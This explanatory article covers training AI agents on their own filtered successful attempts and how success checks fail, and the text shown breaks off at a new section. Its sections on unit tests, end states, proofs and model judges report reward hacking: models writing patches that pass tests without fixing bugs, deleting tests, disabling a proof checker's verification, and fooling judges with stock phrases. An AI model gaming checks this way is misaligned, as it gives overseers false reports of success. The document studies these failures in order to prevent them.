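# Training AI Agents on Their Own Successful Attempts: Method, Costs and the Effect of Errors in Measuring Success

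## How an agent produces its own training data

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, such as repairing a program or ordering something on a website. Developers train most language models on text that people wrote, but little of that text is suitable for training agents. The internet has many finished bug fixes, for example, but very few records of every command a programmer typed to produce one. An agent can produce such records itself. It attempts many tasks, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and developers train the model on those. The improved model then attempts more tasks. Researchers first used this kind of loop for board games, then for school mathematics, and now use it for longer work such as software repair.

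### One bug, many attempts

For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 repair tasks from the public history of 11 Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue (a bug report or request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub) and the project's code at the time. On average, the issue is about 240 words long and the code about 340,000 lines. The agent has a command line and a file editor, and works inside a container, a sealed-off system with everything the project needs to run. The container and the code in it are the environment, meaning the software the agent acts in.

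In one attempt, the agent might search the code for a function that the issue mentions, open the file and write a short script that reproduces the bug. It might then edit a line, run the script, see it fail again and edit a different line. The full record of the attempt, called a trajectory, contains the agent's reasoning, its actions and whatever the environment returned. The successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

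After the agent's attempt, the task's tests run. Tasks in this collection have 761 tests on average, about ten of which fail on the original code and pass once the human programmer's repair is in place. The attempt counts as a success if it makes those tests pass without breaking what worked before. The procedure that marks an attempt as passed or failed is the success check, which papers often call a verifier. It does not assess the agent's reasoning or whether the edit resembles the human one.

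An attempt that passes is called a kept trajectory and goes into the training data. The rest are discarded. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the kept trajectories. Pan and colleagues call this rejection sampling fine-tuning or filtered behaviour cloning. One pass through sampling, filtering and training is called a round.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug on Monday's attempt and miss it on Tuesday's. Its success rate on a task, written p, is the probability that one attempt truly succeeds. A task contributes training data only if some attempt at it passes, so a second quantity matters too: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

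pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the agent's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 10%, ten attempts produce at least one success 65% of the time, and 29 attempts raise that to 95%. If p is 0.1%, ten attempts produce at least one success about 1% of the time.

The formula holds for one task at a time, but it gives badly wrong results when applied to the average success rate over a collection of tasks, which is the figure papers report. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reports pass@k for one agent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-only world), InterCode-SQL (database queries) and Wordcraft (a game of combining elements into new ones). The last column below shows what the formula gives from the average.

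| Tasks | One attempt | Five attempts, measured | Five attempts, formula on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 96% | 99.9% |
| InterCode-SQL | 75% | 82% | 99.9% |
| Wordcraft | 55% | 72% | 98.2% |

The gap arises because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest, the share it solves stays at 75% however many times it tries. The database queries look close to that extreme. Sarukkai and colleagues also ran their model with little randomness in its output, which probably pushed the probability of success on each task towards zero or one. Extra attempts therefore produce fewer new successes for training than the average suggests, and most tasks that an agent fails five times in a row are ones it is unlikely to solve in the next few attempts.

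### When the check is wrong

The success check can make two kinds of error, which the description so far has ignored. A false positive is a failed attempt that the check passes, such as an edit that stops the reported error but breaks a case that no test covers. A false negative is a successful attempt that the check rejects, such as a sound repair whose error message differs by one word from the message a test expects. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the check passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. The share of bad trajectories in the training set depends on both rates and on p, because an agent that rarely succeeds produces many failed attempts that the check could wrongly pass.

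Some false positives are accidents, but others are exploitable errors, which follow a pattern that the agent can learn to produce, on purpose or by habit. To find either kind, developers need a trusted check. This is a more reliable and more expensive evaluation, such as a careful human review, that they never use as the training signal.

An attempt that truly succeeds can still be a poor example. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful trajectories led to failures when the agent later used them as examples, because they had succeeded despite bad decisions. The check correctly counted these as successes, but it tests only the final result, and an agent that imitates the whole trajectory also imitates the bad decisions. In mathematics, researchers also use "false positive" for a correct answer that the model reached by faulty reasoning.

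### Why the filter matters

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from text it wrote itself. Without the filter it can't, on average.

Fine-tuning makes the text in the training set more probable. If that set is a fair sample of everything the agent does, then an action the agent takes 30% of the time fills 30% of the relevant examples, and a model that fits the examples perfectly will take that action 30% of the time. In symbols, let π(y) be the probability that the agent produces trajectory y. The average push that imitation gives to the model's weights is

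Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. A particular batch will still nudge the model somewhere, by the luck of the draw, but the nudges have no preferred direction. The training rule in Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), *Beyond Human Data*, leads to the same place. It weights each sample by its reward, and if every sample earns the same reward, the best-fitting model is the one that wrote the samples. (All this concerns the agent's own reasoning and actions. The environment's replies are a different matter, since the model did not write them.)

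Keeping only the attempts that pass the tests shifts the training data towards the approach that works more often. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before editing in half of its attempts and edits straight away in the other half, and that the careful approach works 40% of the time and the hasty one 10%. Out of 100 attempts, 20 careful ones and 5 hasty ones pass the tests, a success rate of 25%. Careful attempts therefore make up 80% of the training set, compared with 50% of all attempts. If training changes only how often the agent uses each approach, and the agent matches this new mix, its success rate rises to 34%, and a further round takes it to about 38%. The rate can approach 40% this way but not exceed it, unless training also improves how the agent carries out the careful approach.

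The model produced those 25 trajectories itself, so the only new information was each one's test result. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) writes the filter as a factor of one or zero that multiplies each attempt's contribution to the weight update. Without the zeros, the contributions would tend to cancel when summed.

The information that filtering adds can be measured in bits. If an attempt passes the check with probability p, filtering turns the agent's distribution π(y) into π(y)/p over the trajectories that pass. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the filtered distribution from the original, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is log₂(1/p) bits. A kept attempt therefore carries one bit if the agent solves the task half the time, three bits if it solves it one time in eight, and none if it always solves it. This is information about what passes the check,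 which is the same as information about success only if the check is right.

A model's own attempts can give some indication of which answers are correct, even without an outside check. Singh and colleagues mention earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who had no correct answers to compare with and kept whichever answer most of the model's attempts produced. This can help to the extent that the majority answer tends to be correct. But if the model consistently makes the same mistake, a majority vote will keep it, while a test suite might catch it.

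### Self-training, distillation and examples in the prompt

The cancellation argument applies only to self-training, where the trajectories come from the model being trained or its own previous version. In distillation, they come from a different model, usually a stronger one. Pan and colleagues used distillation for their main results, training smaller open models on 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In separate experiments, they trained a model on its own trajectories.

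In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's attempts, which contain text the student was unlikely to produce itself. Even unfiltered attempts would change the student's behavior, though filtering can improve the result. A gain from distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student could have improved as much by training on its own attempts.

Published terms do not consistently distinguish training on a model's own samples from training on another model's. "Rejection sampling fine-tuning" began as a name for training on samples from the model's own family, yet *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the procedure with a teacher such as GPT-4 writing the responses. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as self-improving even if it uses teacher models, provided that the loop runs without continuous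 human supervision. That definition is reasonable for a survey of automation, but it does not establish where the new information came from, so one has to check which model wrote the samples.

An agent can also reuse its successes without any training. Sarukkai and colleagues stored the successful trajectories of an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in a database, which started with 18 examples from people. At each decision, the agent retrieved the trajectories most similar to its situation (six in ALFWorld) and received them in its prompt as examples. After the agent had attempted each of 3,500 training tasks once, its success rate on new ALFWorld tasks had risen from 73% to 89%, about what the larger GPT-4o achieved with only the original 18 examples. The gains were smaller on Wordcraft (55% to 64%) and the database-query tasks (75% to 79%).

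Much of the gain on ALFWorld came early, with the success rate reaching 84% after 100 training tasks. Results varied noticeably between runs of the same procedure, and some added trajectories made the agent worse. When Sarukkai and colleagues instead kept, for each task, the trajectory that had most often accompanied later successes, the success rate on Wordcraft rose further, to 72%. To do this, they had to build several databases in parallel, which took several times as many model calls during collection.

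Putting examples from a database in the prompt is a serious alternative to changing the weights, and it is easy to try. The database works with any model that can read it, and deleting a bad example removes its influence on later prompts. However, the agent has to read its examples again at every step of every task, whereas fine-tuning is done once and keeps the prompt short.

### Where the method came from

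The loop is older than language-model agents. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied a version called expert iteration to the board game Hex. The expert was a slow tree search that simulated thousands of games before each move, and a fast neural network learned to imitate the moves it found. The network then guided the next search, making it stronger and giving the network better moves to copy. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used such a loop to learn Go from random play, without human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Success is unusually easy to check in Go because the rules determine who won.

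Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning in 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning on arithmetic and common-sense questions, and they trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. They had no tree search to find better moves, so the improvement had to come from the filter. The filter's main limitation, which they also ran into, is that a question the model never gets right adds no training data. For those questions, they showed the model the correct answer, let it write reasoning that led there, and trained on the result as though it had received no hint. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

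*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for a single round with up to 100 samples per question. It found that the number of different correct solutions mattered more than the total number of correct ones. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model got about 53 of its 100 samples right on a typical training question, but only about five of those used distinct calculations. The 33-billion-parameter model got 89 right, with fewer than three distinct, and gained nothing from the training. The paper attributes this to the larger model overfitting the training questions. The result also fits the arithmetic above, since a model can learn very little from a filter that keeps nine in ten of its samples.

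Singh and colleagues returned to using several rounds of training in a method they called ReST-EM, with larger models and harder problems in mathematics and programming. Training on a model's own filtered solutions worked better than training on human-written solutions, although the gains diminished after a couple of rounds.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied large-scale reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers. It sampled 16 answers to each question, scored them by fixed rules, mainly for correctness, and compared each score with the group average. Training made answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable, so the model also learned from failed answers when the group included successful ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final model was also trained with filtered fine-tuning. For this,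 DeepSeek-AI took a version partway through training, sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 reasoning examples. The model was weaker at software engineering, where evaluating each attempt took so long that the company had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively. One of the two remedies it proposed was rejection sampling on software tasks.

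## Choosing tasks and writing the success check

The loop runs its success check thousands of times, so checking an attempt has to take much less time and computation than making one. The attempt also has to produce something a program can inspect, such as a number, an edited file or a database row. The program has to inspect something that closely reflects what the person who set the task wants.

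This last condition causes most of the problems. A check can use a booking site's database to confirm that the agent reserved a seat on Friday's cheapest flight to Rome, which is nearly all the customer wanted. "Make the failing test pass" is just as easy to check, but an agent can pass the check by deleting the test. For "write a useful summary of this contract", no end state shows whether the agent succeeded, so someone has to judge the text.

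Most success checks belong to one of five kinds.

| Check | What it tests | What it misses | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer equals a stored one | Faulty reasoning, and correct answers in another form | Rejects correct answers |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Behavior on all other inputs | Accepts wrong programs, unless the tests are too specific |
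| End-state check | Whether a website, file or database ends up as required | Anything it does not read, including side effects | Accepts bad results if it reads too little |
| Proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Whether the statement expresses the intended problem | Either, through a badly written statement |
| Model judge with a rubric | Whether a language model thinks the work meets written criteria | What the judge cannot verify or the criteria leave out | Accepts bad work |

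The last column gives only tendencies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the direction of error depends more on what a check inspects and who built it than on the kind of check.

### Answer matching

An answer checker takes the final number or expression from an attempt, tidies its format using hand-written rules and compares it with the stored answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematics questions, using GPT-4o's judgment of each answer as the standard. GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000 answers. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, a false negative rate of 14%, and only 78% on one of the harder collections. Such rules can fail to match 90°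 with 0.5π, or three hours with 180 minutes. On general science questions, one checker accepted 47% of the correct answers.

The checkers also missed more correct answers as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to compare. The training loop therefore loses a disproportionate share of the rare successes on hard tasks, which are the most informative.

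A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Xin tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the stored ones. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Xin also found a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Before training, developers can find out whether a checker rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones by running it on known answers that have been rewritten in equivalent forms or changed slightly to make them wrong.

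### Unit tests

Unit tests can be easier to pass without solving the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had reviewed for quality. Claude models tried to write patches (code changes) that would pass each task's tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the human fix on more inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any of those patches behaved differently from the fix.

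| Model writing the patches | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the human fix | Same, counting only inputs the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the human fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the human fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One patch defined the required connection variables only for the exact file names that the test used. Other differences from the human fix may be harmless, since a correct fix can differ in ways that nobody specified, so the last column is the safer reading. The bottom row best matches the situation of an agent in training, which does not see the human fix. All these figures count tasks whose tests a model can fool when it tries to, so they are not false positive rates for ordinary attempts.

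Rajan also examined trajectories that had already been used for training. SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs in real projects, came with 5,016 trajectories that had passed their tests and that its developers used to train a repair agent. Among 873 whose patches differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the issue described. A model that reviewed these differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, the figure was 6.4% if both models had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% if only one did. The same procedure gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and a similar one gave 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labeled these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a developer using such data should expect a few in every hundred kept trajectories to be failures.

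Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an audit in which OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests make a task look hard, so the rate across all of SWE-bench Verified is probably much lower. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult collection, were broken.

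Adding model-written tests to block wrong patches can cause the success check to reject correct ones. When Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to write such tests, 65 of the 105 that ran properly (61.9%) failed on the human fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented behavior. A model judge did not reliably tell the good tests from the bad. Of its predictions that a test would block a wrong patch, Rajan could check 61 by running the code, and 31 were correct. A developer can catch bad tests by running each new test on both the reference fix, where it should pass, and the patch it is meant to block, where it should fail.

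### End states and proofs

When an agent orders a blue shirt on a test website, the check can ignore the clicks and read the orders table, since there are many ways to place a correct order. But a check that reads only the item and color will also pass an agent that ordered two shirts or changed the customer's address. Comparing the whole database before and after the attempt catches such side effects, but the developer then has to list every change that a correct attempt may make. If the list omits one, correct attempts that make that change will be marked as failures (false negatives).

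Rajan measured this kind of looseness without an agent. Rajan took the correct output files for 40 scientific computing tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with blanks, and ran each task's real check on the results. On 35 tasks, the check accepted nothing clearly wrong. One of the other five checks tested only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed a file in which the locations the agent had to find were all "not a number". An agent that looks for such gaps may find more. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Thaman in which 13 leading models exploited the checks on tool-use tasks at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

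Proof checkers are the strictest of the five. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small core program checks every step of a proof. This confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody had to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. If it assumes something impossible, a trivial proof will pass. If it drops a necessary condition, the statement may be false, and then no proof can pass. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, whose audit Gupta and Joshi summarize, reported 4,833 findings of these and related kinds in five Lean benchmarks, 398 of which they proved mechanically. The software around the core can also fail. Rajan describes a task whose check accepted a Lean proof after the agent had switched off the core's verification.

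### Model judges

When no program can check the work directly, developers often ask a language model to grade it against a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. This makes many more tasks available, but the check is less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report results from Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where a model judge passed 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same set passed no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If an agent succeeded on one attempt in ten, a judge with the model judge's error rates would pass about 8 true successes and 30 failures in every 100 attempts.

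Rubrics add their own problems. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, when a weak judge disagreed with a panel of stronger models, it was usually too lenient, with a false positive rate of 19.8% on science rubrics and a false negative rate of 4.4%. Even a perfect judge would pass bad work if the rubric didn't cover its flaws.

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to quality. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Gupta and Joshi also cover, tested judges on responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. By contrast, one mathematics grader in the survey accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

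A model judge can be more useful as a supplement to a rule-based checker than as a replacement for it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues applied the rules first and used a model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised recall (the share of correct answers accepted) by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. However, these figures come from a fixed set of answers, and an agent in training may learn to produce answers that fool the judge.

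### Building SWE-Gym

Collecting tasks with real tests takes a lot of work, as the bug-repair tasks described earlier show. Pan and colleagues began with 358 Python projects on GitHub, each with more than 500 stars and a long record of outside contributions. A script extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from the projects' histories.

None of these candidates came with a working environment. Old code needs old versions of other packages, and Python has no universal way to install them. Pan and colleagues therefore focused on 11 projects that had many candidates and were not in SWE-bench, the benchmark they planned to use for evaluation. They grouped tasks by project version to avoid repeating setup, and worked out the required packages from configuration files, build scripts and documentation.

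The researchers then ran the tests on the original code and on the code with the human fix, and kept a task only if more tests passed with the fix. This left 2,438 tasks. The whole process took about 200 hours of the researchers' time and 10,000 CPU core hours, or roughly five minutes and four core hours per finished task. The stored containers take up six terabytes. Nearly a third of the tasks come from the data-analysis library pandas, so training an agent on all the tasks equally would weight its training heavily toward that one project.

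The rule for keeping a task shows that its tests respond to the bug and that the human fix improves the results. It can't show that the tests reject wrong fixes or accept correct ones written another way. SWE-bench's developers validated their tasks with the same script, and Rajan could still pass the tests for many of them without a correct fix. Pan and colleagues also released a simpler subset of 230 tasks. It excludes tasks with poorly described issues and tasks whose tests check the wording of error messages, both likely sources of false negatives.

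### Choosing tasks by difficulty

A sound task can still be useless for an agent that always or never solves it. Filtering teaches the agent nothing new from such a task. Comparing each attempt's score with the group average, as DeepSeek-AI does, doesn't help either, because every attempt in the group has the same score. Developers therefore need to measure the agent's success rate on each task before they spend much on it.

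The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of which success rates are best. A kept attempt carries log₂(1/p) bits, but only a fraction p of attempts are kept, so the average attempt yields

p × log₂(1/p) bits.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its successes provide an average of p log₂(1/p) bits of information per attempt. This average is highest, at 0.53 bits, when p is about 37%. It is 0.33 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.14 at 90%, so by this measure moderately hard tasks are worth more than easy ones. At 1% it falls to 0.07.

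Measuring p takes more than a few attempts. The chance that k independent attempts all have the same outcome is p^k + (1 − p)^k. If an agent has a 10% success rate on a task, it has a 66% chance of failing four attempts in a row, so a developer who discards a task if all four attempts fail will lose about two thirds of the tasks at that level. With 16 attempts, the loss is 19%. It also helps to keep the discarded tasks and try them again later, because the right difficulty changes as the agent improves. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason to prefer environments that adapt over fixed datasets, which can be too hard for an agent at first and too easy later.

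Developers should test a task's success check before measuring the task's difficulty, because a flawed task can also produce a mixture of passes and failures. Suppose a task is impossible as described, but its check wrongly passes one attempt in ten. Its measured success rate will be 10%, so it will look like a good hard task, but every trajectory it contributes to the training data will be wrong.

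### Tasks that agents make

Building tasks by hand is slow, and the tasks become too easy as the agent improves. Models can write new tasks, but they may get the answers wrong. Several recent systems avoid this by taking the answer or the success check from something that already works.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes short programming puzzles and solves them. It proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The puzzle then hides one of the three, so the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Because Python supplies the answers, they are correct as long as the program behaves consistently. The system rejects programs that crash, use packages on a banned list or give different outputs on two runs. The model gets no reward for proposing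 a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success rate, so harder puzzles get a higher reward.

People gave the model no tasks during this training except one trivial example program. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated tasks. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. However, the puzzles are short, and solving them doesn't require an agent to navigate a large codebase.

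*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to real code. An agent receives a working project, finds out how to run its tests, breaks the code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The same model then tries to repair the project, with the original tests as its only description of the problem. The undamaged code passes those tests, so a solution exists.

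Before a bug enters training, the system confirms that the tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail on the damaged code, and that weakening the tests hides some of those failures. It also restores each damaged file separately. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, that file wasn't part of the bug, and the system rejects the whole task. To prevent cheating, the system deletes the project's version history, where the agent could look up the original code, and restores the test files before grading. Training on these bugs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. These gains were larger than those from training the same model in the same environments with human-written issues and tests.

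The agent that makes the bugs also has a reward based on difficulty. It earns 1 − 1.8s for a valid bug, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, so it earns 0.82 when 10% succeed and 0.1 when 50% do. The exceptions are bugs that are always or never repaired, which earn −0.8. An invalid bug earns −1. When Wei and colleagues instead rewarded the agent simply for making valid bugs, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the agent learns little about designing better bugs from a single noisy success rate, and that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste computation without doing harm. This weakens the case for elaborate difficulty rewards, though avoiding the wasted computation is still a good reason to filter tasks by difficulty.

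The instructions for making bugs had a clearer effect. When the agent was told only to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these gave the worst results. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of past changes to the project worked best. A trivial bug can be valid, so validity checks alone don't ensure a good training set. Li and colleagues note that researchers have studied the correctness of generated environments much more than their diversity, complexity or resemblance to real work.

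*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) made larger tasks by removing a working feature from a project and asking the agent to write it again. A model describes the feature's required behavior and writes tests whose expected results come from running the original code. It then checks each test for requirements missing from the description, such as the exact wording of a message. The tests must fail in two fresh containers without the feature and pass in four with the original code. Repeating the runs also catches tests that give inconsistent results.

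Further filters use agents. One searches the environment for leftover copies of the deleted code. Another attempts each task four times, and a reviewing model looks for attempts that the tests seem to have graded wrongly. Finally, a strong model attempts each task several times, and only tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails are kept. *The Midas Touch for Code* (Maier, 2026) reports that 22,575 candidates entered this process and 5,545 tasks came out. The original code for a typical task is 142 lines long. The model review is probably the weakest of these filters, given how often Rajan's model judge was wrong about tests, although here the reviewer can see what happened when real attempts ran.

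After reinforcement learning on the 5,545 filtered tasks, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 improved from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a software repair benchmark, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Filtering mattered more than quantity, since training on a random 3,000 of the filtered tasks gave 19.1% on DeepSWE, while training on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks gave 17.1%. The unfiltered tasks had not been cleaned or checked at any stage, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from better checks or better-chosen difficulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, training on the full filtered set gave a score only 0.6 points higher than training on the unfiltered one.

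Developers can also keep an existing task and its check but change the environment. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find a weakness in an agent's attempts and alter the environment to target it. If the task is to put a clean mug on the desk, the altered version might start with the mug hidden in a drawer, or show the agent only part of the room's description. The system tests each change with new attempts and rejects changes that make the task impossible or leave it too easy. The original human-built check still determines whether the mug is on the desk.

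Most of the paper's results come from extracting written advice from the agent's attempts and adding it to the agent's prompt, without changing the model's weights. With advice from altered environments, the agent succeeded on 70.4% of unfamiliar household tasks, compared with 61.4% with advice from the original environments. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 2.7 points, about as large as the variation between runs. With reinforcement learning instead, the altered environments raised success on familiar types of household task from 81.4% to 87.9% but slightly lowered it on unfamiliar types, from 89.6% to 88.8%. The altered tasks reuse the original success check, which avoids the risk of writing a bad new one but carries over any errors in the original.

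## Sampling attempts, filtering them and training on the rest

With tasks and success checks in place, a developer can run the loop itself. One round has seven steps.

1. Sample n attempts at each training task with the current agent.
2. Run the success check on every attempt and discard the failures.
3. Discard duplicates and malformed trajectories, such as those that hit a length limit.
4. Keep at most c trajectories per task.
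5. Fine-tune a model on the kept trajectories, counting only the tokens that the agent wrote.
6. Measure the new agent's success rate on tasks it has not trained on.
7. If the rate has risen, return to step 1 with the new agent.

Published versions differ at nearly every step, and some of the choices change what the agent learns.

### Sampling and filtering

The number of attempts depends mainly on the resources each attempt takes. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) sampled only four answers per question, but trained on each batch of 1,024 questions before sampling the next.

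The developer also sets the temperature, which controls how random the agent's choice of words is. NVIDIA's tutorial *Offline Training (SFT/DPO)* recommends a low temperature and one attempt per task for data that a model will imitate. This gives consistent trajectories and suits an agent that already does well. But if the agent's most likely attempt at a task fails, the task will probably add nothing to the training data. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and Xiong and colleagues used 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

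Some attempts pass the check but still make bad examples. An agent might fix the bug and then repeat the same command until it reaches the length limit, and a model trained on that attempt will learn to do the same. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, therefore counted every answer that reached the limit as a failure. Length filters can also be too strict. NVIDIA's example code keeps only successes of 3 to 15 turns, while the successful software repairs that Pan and colleagues collected averaged about 19.

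When a task has several successes, the developer has to choose among them. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), which trains coding agents on a stronger model's attempts, kept the shortest passing trajectory per task in one of its comparisons. Short trajectories take less compute to train on and contain fewer unnecessary steps, but an agent can also save steps by skipping useful work. In the earlier example, an agent reproduces the bug first in half of its attempts (40% of which succeed) and edits straight away in the other half (10%). If it makes eight attempts and the developer keeps a random success, 20% of the kept trajectories skip reproducing the bug. If the successes that skip this step are always shorter and the developer keeps the shortest, the share rises to 37%. Choosing at random, or choosing successes that differ from each other, avoids this bias.

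### One round with 1,000 tasks

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and its success rate ranges from 90% on the easiest tasks to 1% on the hardest. The table gives the expected results, assuming the success check makes no errors.

| Success rate | Tasks | Tasks with a success | Successful attempts | Share of successes | Kept, at most two per task | Share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
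| 90% | 300 | 300 | 2,160 | 61% | 600 | 44% |
| 50% | 300 | 299 | 1,200 | 34% | 588 | 43% |
| 10% | 200 | 114 | 160 | 4.5% | 151 | 11% |
| 1% | 200 | 15 | 16 | 0.5% | 16 | 1% |

Without a cap, the easiest tasks supply 61% of the training set and the 400 hardest supply 5%, although the agent has little left to learn from the easiest ones. One of Chaudhry's training sets had no cap, and hard problems made up 34 of its 100 problems but only 595 of its 7,961 kept answers.

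Keeping at most two successful trajectories per task raises the 400 hardest tasks' share of the training data to 12%. It also discards about 2,200 valid trajectories, so a developer with few tasks may prefer a higher cap. Singh and colleagues kept up to ten solutions per problem. A developer can also keep every success but give each one less weight when its task has many.

None of this helps with the 272 tasks that produced no success. Eight more attempts at each of the 400 hardest tasks, or 3,200 attempts in total, would produce a first success on about 49 of the tasks with a 10% success rate and 14 of those with a 1% success rate.

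### Training on the kept trajectories

Training usually minimizes the sum of −log π(token) over the agent's tokens only. Test output and file contents stay in the input, so the model learns to respond to them but not to predict them. Programmers call this masking. Some researchers leave the environment's text in the sum, hoping that the model will learn how the environment behaves. Yang, Li and colleagues did this for household and shopping tasks in *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024). The risk is that long program outputs take up much of the training.

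The training input should also match what the agent saw when it acted. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer and sees only its five most recent screenshots and a compressed written history. If its training examples included every screenshot, the model could learn to rely on images it won't have in use.

Each round can fine-tune either the original model or the latest one. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems. Both did about equally well on the kind of problem used in training, but restarting from the original model did substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. Restarting limits how far the weights can drift over many rounds, though the model can still learn the previous agent's habits, because that agent generated the new training data. Continuing from the latest model is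 the natural choice when rounds are very short, since restarting would discard almost all of the training each time.

More rounds can be better than more samples. Singh and colleagues' largest model solved 41.9% of test problems in mathematics after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. On their smaller set of programming problems, however, a second round made the test results worse, even though the success rate on the training problems kept rising. Step 6 therefore requires unseen tasks. For software repair, it is safest to take them from projects that the agent never trained on.

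A single evaluation may not be enough to tell whether a round helped. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) ran each evaluation seven times and found that two evaluations of the same model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could differ by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

### The link to reinforcement learning

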